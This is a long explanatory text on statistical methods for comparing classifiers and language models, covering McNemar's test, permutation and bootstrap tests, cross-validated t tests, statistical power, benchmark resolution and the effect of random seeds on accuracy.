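McNemar's test works because accuracy is an average of item scores, which many other measures are not. F1, a common measure for spam filters, is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of spam messages the filter catches, FP the number of legitimate messages it flags, and FN the number of spam messages it misses. One more mistake lowers F1 by an amount that depends on the other results, so there is no item score to average and no simple formula for the variance.

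F1 can also rank classifiers differently from accuracy. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 items are spam. A misses 180 of them and flags 80 legitimate messages, while B misses 110 and flags 190. The totals are still 260 and 300 mistakes, but A's F1 is 62.9% and B's is 65.9%. McNemar's p-value of 0.005 is evidence that A is more accurate, but it doesn't test the difference in F1.

Keller, Bengio and Wong (2005) noted in *Benchmarking Non-Parametric Statistical Tests* that researchers used significance tests less often for such measures than for classification error, although suitable tests already existed. The two most useful are the permutation test and the paired bootstrap. Both need the two classifiers' answers to every item and work with any score that can be computed from those answers.

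The permutation test, also called approximate randomisation, starts from the idea that if the classifiers are equally good, it should not matter which classifier gave which answer.

1. Calculate the difference between the two scores on the real data.
2. For each item, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two classifiers' answers to that item.
3. Recalculate both scores and the difference between them.
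4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, perhaps 10,000.
5. Count the shuffles in which the difference was at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Add 1 to this count and to the number of shuffles, and divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

Applied to accuracy, this is the exact version of McNemar's test. Swaps change nothing on the 1,800 items where both classifiers were right or both were wrong. On each of the other 200, either classifier is equally likely to be counted as the correct one. The p-value for A and B would therefore be close to 0.0057, varying between sets of 10,000 shuffles with a standard deviation of about 0.0008.

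The paired bootstrap simulates drawing new test sets. It draws 2,000 items at random from the test set with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It keeps both classifiers' answers for each item drawn, calculates the difference in their scores, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. For the accuracies of A and B, it runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points, close to the interval from the formula. Drawing separate items for A and for B would lose the pairing and bring back the wider interval of the two-proportion test.

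To get a p-value from the bootstrap, the researcher must subtract the observed difference from every bootstrap difference. The resampled sets come from data in which A leads by 2 points, so their differences centre on 2, but under the null hypothesis they would centre on zero. After the subtraction, about 50 of the 10,000 differences are at least 2 points from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.005.

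Permutation tests and the bootstrap address slightly different hypotheses. The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the two classifiers' answers are interchangeable. Two spam filters can have the same F1 without meeting this condition, for instance if one misses more spam and the other flags more legitimate mail. The bootstrap doesn't assume interchangeability, but it relies on the test set being representative of the population, so a permutation test is safer for a p-value on a small test set. The bootstrap is more useful when the size of the difference matters, because it also provides a confidence interval.

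All of these paired methods need adjusting when items come in groups, such as five questions about one passage. In the permutation test, one coin toss per passage decides whether to swap all its answers, and in the bootstrap, whole passages are drawn instead of single items. McNemar's test has a similar extension for groups of equal size. If D is the number of items in a group that only A got right minus the number that only B got right, then z is the sum of D over all groups divided by the square root of the sum of D². With one item per group, this is McNemar's formula. If the 200 discordant items came in pairs from 100 passages, and only A got both items right in 60 passages and only B did in the other 40, z would be 40/√400, or 2.0, and the p-value would be 0.046 instead of 0.005.

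### Dietterich's experiments

In 1998, Dietterich compared five tests for deciding which of two learning algorithms produces more accurate classifiers from a small data set, where each item used for testing leaves one fewer for training. Textbooks and lecture notes on machine learning still cite the results when they recommend McNemar's test. McNemar's test and the two-proportion test both used a single split, with two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing. The other three involved training each algorithm several times and applying a t test, which compares an average difference with the variation between differences.

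| Test | Data used | False positives in simulation | False positives with real algorithms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion | One split | Too many in some cases | Acceptable | Low |
| McNemar | One split | Acceptable | Acceptable | Moderate |
| Resampled t | Many random splits | Far too many | Not tried | Not tried |
| 10-fold cross-validated t | Ten equal parts, each used once for testing | Acceptable | Up to twice the target | Highest |
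| 5×2 cross-validated t | Five random splits into halves | Acceptable | Acceptable | Slightly above McNemar |

Dietterich designed the simulation to be hard on the tests. It gave each item a fixed probability of being misclassified by algorithm A and another for B, without running any learning algorithm. These were the two classifiers from the previous section, weak on opposite halves of the population. The two-proportion test reported false differences between them when a sample had too many items from one half. McNemar's test avoided this because the classifiers also disagreed on many items in both directions, which made the test's denominator larger.

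The resampled t test did worst. Dietterich called it the most popular test in machine learning at the time, but concluded that nobody should use it. It repeatedly divides the same data at random into training and test items, so every split draws on the same unbalanced sample. More splits made the problem worse, because the t test treats each one as new evidence.

The simulation left out the effect of the training data, so Dietterich then tested two real algorithms on an artificial problem, letter recognition and diabetes prediction. C4.5 builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about an item's features, and nearest neighbour gives each item the label of the most similar training item. Measuring false positives requires two equally accurate algorithms, so Dietterich weakened the better one until they matched. Nearest neighbour was better on the artificial problem and the letters,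 so he distorted its measure of similarity. On the diabetes data, where C4.5 was better, he made it commit random errors.

Only the 10-fold cross-validated test now gave too many false positives. Any two of its ten training sets share most of their items, so the ten differences are not independent. The two-proportion test had an acceptable false-positive rate but low power.

To measure power, Dietterich removed part of the handicap, so that one algorithm was better by a known amount. The 10-fold test detected the most differences, and he suggested it for researchers who mind missing a real difference more than reporting a false one. The other tests had poor power. On the letters, even a gap of at least ten percentage points was detected only about a third of the time. The data sets had only 300 items, which left 100 for testing in the single-split tests.

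Dietterich still saw "no justification for ever employing" the uncorrected two-proportion test. The real-data results alone hardly support such a strong verdict, since they show only that the test is conservative. The better argument is that the correction needs no extra data. Anyone who can score both classifiers on a shared test set can also count the discordant items, and Dietterich showed that putting this count into the standard error turns the two-proportion test into McNemar's. The verdict doesn't extend to classifiers scored on separate samples, where there are no pairs.

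The false positive rate of McNemar's test stayed within the 5% target in all of these experiments, even though the test doesn't account for how a new training set or random seed would change the classifiers. With only 100 test items, sampling error may have been large enough to hide that variation, but it may not be with thousands of items. Dietterich advised using McNemar's test to compare algorithms only when the variation is believed to be small, and called the conclusions tentative because they rested on two algorithms and three data sets.

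### The 5×2 cross-validation test

Dietterich devised the 5×2 test to measure the effect of the training data directly. The researcher divides the data at random into two halves, trains both algorithms on one half and tests them on the other, then exchanges the halves and repeats. This gives two differences in accuracy, d and d′, whose estimated variance is s² = (d − d′)²/2. After five rounds, each with a new random division, the test statistic is

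t = d₁ / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²) / 5)

where d₁ is the first difference from the first round. If the algorithms are equally accurate, t roughly follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and a value beyond 2.57 in either direction is significant at the 0.05 level.

The numerator uses only one of the ten differences because Dietterich had found that a single difference behaved better than the average. In ordinary cross-validation, the average was occasionally far from the truth because the parts are correlated. Each round splits the data in half so that its two training sets have no items in common. Dietterich settled on five rounds by trial and error. With fewer, the variance estimate was too noisy, and with more, the rounds reused too much of the same data.

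Because t uses only one of the ten differences, it can change with the order of the two halves, which is arbitrary. Suppose that A leads by 4 points on one half and 2 on the other in the first round, and that s² averages 2 over the five rounds. If the 4 comes first, t is 2.83 and the p-value is 0.04. If the 2 comes first, t is 1.41 and the p-value is 0.22. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, removed the problem by combining all ten differences. His statistic is the sum of their squares divided by twice the sum of the five variances, and it follows approximately an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. In simulations, the new test had fewer false positives and more power than the original.

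Dietterich recommended McNemar's test when an algorithm can run only once and the 5×2 test when it can run ten times. The 5×2 test was slightly more powerful but took ten times the computation. It also trains on only half the data, so its result applies to the full data set only if the gap between the algorithms would be similar with twice as many training items.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Block-regularized 5 × 2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms*. Their method cuts the data into eight blocks and builds the five divisions from them, so that training sets from different rounds always share about a quarter of the data. Random halves can overlap much more by chance. Each training and testing run yields a 2×2 table like the one for A and B, and the method merges the ten tables into one for McNemar's test. Adding up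 separate McNemar statistics would be wrong because the tables are correlated. They compared the new test with 14 existing ones on simulated and real data sets and found that it had reasonable false-positive rates and the best overall performance.

Their analysis also shows that ten tables from the same data can be worth much less than ten independent ones. It concerns e, the proportion of items on which the algorithms disagree. When n items are divided into halves, the estimate of e from one table has a variance of 2e(1 − e)/n. Averaging over ten independent tables would cut this to a tenth. But if tables from the same round are uncorrelated and tables from different rounds have a correlation of ½, the highest that Yang and colleagues expect in practice, ten tables only halve the variance, as two independent tables would.

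## How small a difference can a test set detect?

With 2,000 items, McNemar's test detects a true 2-point gap between classifiers like A and B about 80% of the time, but a true 1-point gap only about 29% of the time. These percentages are the test's power. A researcher can calculate power before scoring anything, using the number of items, the size of the gap and how often the classifiers disagree. By convention, experimenters aim for power of at least 80%.

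### The number of items

A two-sided test at the 0.05 level reports a difference when the measured gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap lands beyond this threshold half the time, so the power is 50%. To reach 80%, the true gap must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution is above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true gap, δ, must therefore be about 2.80 standard errors. The squared standard error is the variance of the difference on one item divided by n, so

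n ≈ 7.85 × (variance on one item) / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. In the paired test, the variance on one item is very nearly d, the share of discordant items. In the two-proportion test it is 2p(1 − p). This gives

paired: n ≈ 7.85 d / δ²

two-proportion: n ≈ 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

In the example, d is 0.10 and 2p(1 − p) is 0.24. The table shows how many items each test needs.

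| True gap | Paired test | Two-proportion test, items per classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 760 |
| 3 points | 870 | 2,100 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 4,730 |
| 1 point | 7,850 | 18,900 |
| 0.5 points | 31,400 | 75,600 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items. With 2,000 items, the paired test can detect a gap as small as 1.98 points, and the two-proportion test can detect one as small as 3.07 points. With the 1,000 items of the development set, the paired test can detect a gap as small as 2.80 points.

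The last column assumes that each classifier labelled a separate sample. If both labelled the same items and the researcher used the two-proportion test anyway, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 3,770 items. That is fewer than the 4,730 for separate samples because the measured gap varies less than the test assumes, but still nearly twice the number needed for McNemar's test.

The number of test items needed to detect a gap in accuracy depends on the share of discordant items as well as the size of the gap. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives this number for pairs of the ten best models on an open leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Two of the models were 1.73 points apart and disagreed on 3% of the questions, so 778 questions would have been enough to detect the gap. Another two were 1.88 points apart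 but disagreed on 26%, so detecting the gap would have taken 5,787 questions.

Nobody knows d exactly before the experiment, but it has limits. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper on medical tests, puts it between the accuracy gap and the share of disagreements expected if the two tests erred independently. For accuracies of 87% and 85%, these limits are 2% and 24%, so detecting a 2-point gap could take anywhere from fewer than 400 items to about 4,730. Scoring both classifiers on the development set and counting the disagreements can narrow this range. The paper also uses a more exact formula, by Miettinen, which gives 1,944 items for the example instead of 1,960, so the simple formula is accurate enough for planning.

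If the test items come in groups, the required number of items is multiplied by the design effect. This effect depends on the correlation within groups between the item-by-item differences of the two classifiers, and that correlation can be much weaker or stronger than the one between a single classifier's scores. Testing many pairs of classifiers also raises the required number. For example, a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies it by 2.11.

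### What low power does to published results

When a test has low power, researchers miss real improvements, and the improvements they do find look too large. With 2,000 items and 200 disagreements, A must lead by at least 1.96 × √200 = 27.7 items on the test set, or 1.39 points, for the difference to be significant under McNemar's test. If A's true lead is 1 point, every significant result in A's favor therefore exaggerates it.

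| True gap | Power with 2,000 items | Average gap among significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 11% | 1.72 points |
| 1 point | 29% | 1.83 points |
| 2 points | 81% | 2.24 points |
| 3 points | 99% | 3.02 points |

When a test has low power, the size of a significant gap is a poor guide to the true gap. Among significant results, a classifier that is 0.5 points better would show almost the same average lead as one that is 1 point better. About 3.5% of the significant results for the 0.5-point gap would favour the less accurate classifier.

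Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error, and the chance that a significant result has the wrong direction the type S (sign) error. Medical trials have the same problem. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median power of a collection of randomised medical trials was 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that the exaggeration always decreases as power rises, and showed that when power is below 50%, the confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less often than they should. A stricter significance level makes the exaggeration worse because it lowers power.

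An effect that reaches significance in a small sample is not necessarily strong. Only a large observed difference can reach significance in a small sample, and luck is often what makes the difference large enough. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* discusses the fallacy of assuming that such an effect must be strong, which Loken and Gelman named "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger".

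*The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) points out that the exaggeration also spoils the planning of later experiments. Suppose a team reads that A leads by 1.83 points and wants to confirm it. The formula gives about 2,340 items for 80% power. If the true lead is 1 point, an experiment of that size has only 33% power, and the team will probably conclude that the first result didn't replicate.

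It is a mistake to calculate a test's power from the gap it has just measured, because the true gap may be quite different. A's measured lead of 2 points gives a power of 81%, but the confidence interval for the true lead runs from 0.62 to 3.38 points, and the power at those two ends is 14% and more than 99%. Power calculated from the measured gap also adds no information beyond the p-value, since a p-value of 0.005 always corresponds to a power of about 80%.

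### Why a non-significant result doesn't show equality

If A's true lead is 1 point, the paired test misses it in 71% of experiments with 2,000 items, so a non-significant result can't show that there is no gap.

For example, if A had been right on 110 of the 200 discordant items, the p-value would be 0.16, but the confidence interval, −0.39 to 2.39 points, would include a 2-point lead.

To argue that two classifiers are about equally accurate, a researcher should first choose the largest gap that is too small to matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. Suppose that gap is 1 point and the classifiers have 10% disagreement. A test set of 2,000 items is then too small, because the interval extends 1.39 points either side of the measured gap, even if the measured gap is zero. The interval can fit within 1 point only with more than 3,840 items, and it takes about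 10,500 to have an 80% chance of this when the classifiers really are equal. That is more than it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gap.

*JudgeSense* (2026) corrected a mistake of this kind in its earlier version. It measures how sensitive language models are to prompt wording when they judge other text. The first version used three models from one vendor and reported no effect on judgements of factual accuracy. In the later version, only four of 24 models had estimates within the range that the researchers had declared too small to matter. Many of the individual estimates were also smaller than the smallest effect the data could detect.

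### How much power comparisons have had

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, made the first broad estimate of power in language processing. They estimated it by simulation, which works for any test:

1. Assume a true gap and a rate of agreement between the two classifiers.
2. Work out how often each classifier alone would be right. With 90% agreement and a 2-point gap, the better one wins on 6% of items and the other on 4%.
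3. Draw thousands of artificial test sets with these probabilities and run McNemar's test on each.
4. Count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

In the simulation with these figures, a test set of 500 items gave a power of about 25% and an exaggeration ratio of 1.9, while 2,000 items gave a power of nearly 80% and a ratio of 1.1. The formula gives a power of 29% for 500 items, slightly more than the simulation. The difference is probably due to the version of the test, since *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* showed that some versions are less powerful than others.

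Card and colleagues applied the method to GLUE, at the time the best-known collection of language-understanding tasks. They used predictions from ten strong models to fit an equation that predicts two models' agreement from their accuracies. For accuracies of 87% and 85%, it predicts agreement on 90% of items, the same as for A and B. For each test set, the table shows the smallest gain over the best model of May 2020 that could be detected with 80% power, and the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

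| Task | Average claimed gain (points) | Detectable gap (points) | Best accuracy | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 1.72 | 5.26 | 94.5% | 147 |
| MRPC | 0.63 | 1.62 | 92.0% | 1,725 |
| SST-2 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 97.2% | 1,821 |
| RTE | 3.89 | 1.23 | 91.7% | 3,000 |
| QNLI | 1.31 | 0.55 | 97.5% | 5,463 |
| MNLI (matched) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 91.6% | 9,796 |
| QQP | 0.36 | 0.11 | 91.0% | 390,965 |

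On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. The larger sets look adequate on average because the averages include big early gains that later models could not repeat. The next improvement that Card and colleagues predicted from the trend exceeded the detectable gap on only one of nine test sets, QNLI. They also estimated that 46% of 57 past claims of improvement had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. These are estimates because most of the papers had not reported a test.

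The prediction of agreement is the weakest part of the method because it is based on ten similar models. But results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark, support the general approach. Across 144 submitted models, the gaps and agreement rates on the validation data correlated almost perfectly with those on the test data. Of 143 submissions compared with the previous best, 19 had a large enough lead on the validation data for 80% power, and 14 of these (74%) were significantly better on the test data. The method only works if nobody has tuned the models so heavily on the validation data that their scores on it are inflated.

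GLUE stopped separating the best models long ago, and newer benchmarks have the same problem, partly because each task now takes much longer to write and run. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines the official leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks. The top ten scores spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 but only 3.6 two years later, when neighbours were at most 1.4 points apart. A paired test corrected for multiple comparisons has 80% power to detect a difference of about 6.3 points, and none of the 45 pairs in the top ten differed significantly.

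More tasks would not fully solve this, because a scoring error that favours one agent doesn't shrink as the test set grows. A separate project, SWE-ABS, used stricter tests to re-check solutions that had passed. Dong and colleagues analysed its results and found that, for the median agent, 17.7% of these solutions were rejected. This share varied by about 2 points between agents, while the scores of agents ranked next to each other typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

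The exact version of McNemar's test needs at least six discordant items to reach significance, even if one classifier is right on all of them. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that a measured gap smaller than 6/n can therefore never be significant on a test set of n tasks. For a 48-task selection from SWE-bench, this limit is 12.5 points, and the true gap would have to be 20.7 points for 80% power. For AssistantBench, with 33 tasks, the limit is 18.2 points, more than the 15.2 points between the best and worst systems. The mid-p version needs only five discordant items, which would lower the limit for the 48 tasks to 10.4 points.

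Differences between rare failure rates are also hard to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a language model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and a new version that halves this rate. Detecting this half-point difference with a two-sided test takes about 4,670 prompts for each model. A test on HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 adversarial prompts, has a power of 19%. These figures treat the two models' results as independent. Running the same prompts through both would help, but a paired test would still need more than 1,000 prompts even if the new version failed only where the old one did.

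### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

A and B are conventional classifiers that give an item the same label every time. A language model's answers to the same item usually vary, and researchers can reduce this extra variation without writing more questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise, and the variation from generating different answers to the same question prediction noise. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. The spread of scores across five runs of a benchmark reflects only prediction noise, because the questions are the same each time, so it doesn't measure how much the score would change on new questions.

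Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the total variance of the paired difference on one question was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. The two-proportion test uses 2p(1 − p), so under this rule a paired test needs about half as many questions. For the shared example, the rule predicts a d of 12%, close to the actual 10%.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model of difficulty. Suppose both models have the same probability u of answering a given question correctly, and that u varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. Under this distribution, most questions are either very easy or very hard. The models disagree on a question with probability 2u(1 − u), which averages exactly p(1 − p) over all questions.

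The rule is useful for planning but has exceptions. Wang found that models whose accuracy is close to random guessing on multiple-choice questions disagree more than the rule predicts. Kotawala's counts show that closely related models can disagree much less. The two MMLU-Pro models with a correlation of 0.93 between their results disagreed on 3% of the questions, while the rule predicts about 21%. It predicts about 23% for the pair that disagreed on 26%. So a researcher comparing a model with a modified version of itself should count the disagreements.

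In paired comparisons, prediction noise, which comes from the answers, was typically larger than data noise, which comes from the questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was usually less than half of the standard error from the answers, so averaging away all the prediction noise would usually help at least as much as having five times as many problems. Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, with two models that each solve about half of them. Wang gives the smallest measured gap that would be significant. The last column adds the true gap needed for 80% power, which is larger.

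| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Just significant | True gap for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

Miller gives a formula for planning such experiments. If each model answers every question K times, then

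n = 7.85 × (ω² + σA²/K + σB²/K) / δ²

where ω² is the data variance of the paired difference, and σA² and σB² are the prediction variances of the two models. In Miller's example, with 198 questions, the detectable gap falls from about 13 points to 7.5 when each model answers ten times instead of once. More answers help less and less, because ω² doesn't shrink. With the same figures, even an unlimited number of answers would leave a detectable gap of 6.6 points.

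Lowering a language model's temperature makes its output less random by making the likeliest words even more likely, but it is not a substitute for averaging. Wang compared two temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Miller warns of the same effect and adds that lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

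Averaging over many answers per question changes what the comparison measures. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, with one model right 60% of the time on each question and another right 61% of the time. With enough answers per question, the 1-point difference becomes significant. But if each model gave its most common answer as its final one, both would get nearly every question right. A researcher who cares about the final answer should therefore test the procedure that produces it, including the majority vote, and accept the wider interval that comes from having one final answer per question.

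## How much does accuracy change when only the random seed changes?

Power calculations treat each classifier as fixed, but retraining with a new seed produces a different classifier. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds can be below 0.1 points or above 10 points, depending on the training method, the amount of training data and whether some runs fail outright. The 0.5 points assumed for the shared example is well inside this range.

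### What the seed controls

The seed controls the initial weights, the order of the training examples and dropout, which randomly switches off units. In image classification, it often also controls data augmentation, which crops, flips or otherwise alters each picture before the network processes it.

The seed controls less in fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller data set, than in training from scratch. When Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), only the last layer, with 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, started from random values. LoRA, a popular method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The seed sets the data order and the starting values of some of these matrices. Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance,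 because the model learns from answers that it generates by random sampling.

Two papers that both report "three seeds" may have varied different things. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), the seed controlled the data order and the sampled answers. In *WinDOM* (2026), the seed also selected the 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool, so the spread across its runs includes some variation from the training data.

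### Why the same seed can give different results

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs), on which most networks train, split large sums among many parallel threads. In some operations each thread adds its part as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names a second cause, self-tuning software that picks among several algorithms. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that changing the hardware can also change the result, because libraries use different routines on different GPUs.

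These rounding differences are tiny, but training can amplify them. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single bit of a network's initial weights and got as much variation in the final predictions as from all the usual sources of randomness. Their networks varied about as much after 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) as after 50.

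With a stable method, rerunning the same seed usually changes the score less than switching seeds does. In *LODESTAR* (2026), one rerun with the same seed moved the average score by 0.10 points, while the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.54 points. An unstable method can give very different scores even with the same seed. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) reports a LoRA run that scored 0.0%, then 75.6% when rerun with the same seed.

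Engineers can remove this variation by making the additions happen in a fixed order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V4 as a leading language model whose training software is deterministic from end to end. Determinism makes a run repeatable, which helps engineers find bugs, but the run is still one of many that the method could have produced.

### Measurements from 2017 to 2021

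Ma and Hovy published an F1 score of 91.21% for their system for finding names in text and concluded that it was significantly better than the system by Lample and colleagues, which had a published score of 90.94%. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, re-ran both systems many times, changing only the seed.

| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation (points) |
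|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21% | 86 | 89.99% | 90.64% | 91.00% | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94% | 41 | 90.19% | 90.81% | 91.14% | 0.18 |

The system with the higher published score was typically the worse one, and none of its 86 reruns reached that score. Reimers and Gurevych also trained 1,830 network configurations twice each, on five language tasks. The median gap between the two runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.72 points, depending on the task, but one pair scored 82.5% and 74.3%. In their 2018 paper, they trained a single configuration 100,000 times on each of seven tasks. On the steadiest task, 95% of pairs of runs were within 0.30 points of each other. On the least steady task, 95% were within 4.32 points, and the largest gap was 9.04 points.

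Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times on four tasks. They combined 25 sets of initial weights with 25 data orders for three of the tasks, and 15 with 15 for the fourth. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.28 points on a sentiment task with 67,000 training examples, and 6.9 points on RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which has only 2,500. Fixing one source of randomness barely reduced the variation on RTE. The standard deviation was 6.6 points among runs with the same initial weights and 6.7 among runs with the same data order.

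They also found that some sets of initial weights did well on all four tasks, which suggests that a seed could be good regardless of the task. The evidence for this is mixed. Their significance tests compared the best and worst seeds, chosen after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the difference. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, compared five seeds, including the popular 42, on 13 tasks and found none that was better on all of them.

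Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the sources of variation on five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in images, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting whether a protein fragment binds to an immune molecule. For each source, they trained 200 times, changing only that source's seed. To vary the data, they drew a new training set at random with replacement each time and tested on the items left out.

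Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. Rerunning the automatic search for training settings caused about as much variance on average as changing the initial weights. The total variance isn't the sum of these amounts, because the sources are not independent.

To check how much of the variance from the data was ordinary sampling error, Bouthillier and colleagues compared the standard deviation they observed on the three classification tasks with √(π(1 − π)/n), the binomial formula behind the two-proportion test. The two were close, so most of this variance probably came from the limited number of test items, and comparatively little from changing the training examples. The variance is therefore less of a concern when two classifiers are scored on the same test set, because a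 paired test removes much of the sampling error they share.

### Test scores vary more than true accuracy

Two runs can have the same true accuracy but score differently on a test set because they make different mistakes. For example, in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the accuracy of five runs on a yes-or-no reading task had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. The variation in test scores across seeds therefore comes from both real differences in true accuracy and luck on particular questions.

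Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, separated the two. The method needs many runs and works as follows.

1. Score every run on the same test set and calculate the variance of the scores.
2. For each test item, find ε, the share of runs that get it wrong.
3. Calculate Σε(1 − ε)/n², which is the variance the scores would have if a run's mistake on one item made no other mistake more or less likely.
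4. Subtract this from the variance in step 1. Apart from a factor of n/(n − 1), the remainder estimates the variance of true accuracy.

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 10,000 test images. He also fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task.

| Training | Standard deviation of test scores (points) | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
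|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Image classifier, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| BERT, base version | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT, large version | 2.24 | 2.08 |

After 64 epochs, some runs of the image classifier scored more than a percentage point higher than others, but their true accuracies were almost identical. A run's score on half of the test images barely predicted its score on the other half. Runs of the large version of BERT, however, did vary in quality.

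In the shared example, the true accuracy of repeated runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and two runs disagree on 10% of items. If a run gets an item wrong with probability ε, two runs disagree on it with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so the average of ε(1 − ε) is 5%. Dividing this by the 2,000 test items gives the variance added by testing on a finite set, which is also a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The test scores of repeated runs would therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 points, and only half of their variance would come from differences in true accuracy.

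Jordan also derived that, for two-class problems where true accuracy barely varies, the variance of test scores across runs is about e/(2n), where e is the error rate. In 511 two-class versions of the image task, this formula predicted the variance far more accurately than the binomial formula did. This is consistent with the check by Bouthillier and colleagues, who drew new test items for each run, as the binomial formula assumes. Jordan kept the test items fixed, so the choice of items could not add to the variance.

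True accuracy varies more between seeds when the test items are a different kind from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet photographs and estimated a standard deviation of 0.03 points on similar photographs but 0.26 points on sketches. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found a more extreme case in speech recognition. Word error rates from six training seeds differed by at most 0.04 points on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, which volunteers record in many accents.

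### Larger language models

The seed often has little effect on accuracy in pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Accuracy was similar across seeds except in two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, whose training loss had suddenly spiked. The runs still differed on individual answers, with agreement of only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

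Scores have also varied little across seeds for models with billions of parameters. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%, and the improvement from the paper's method was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) measured standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.21 points across three seeds. Both papers averaged over several benchmarks, which reduces the effect of chance on any one of them.

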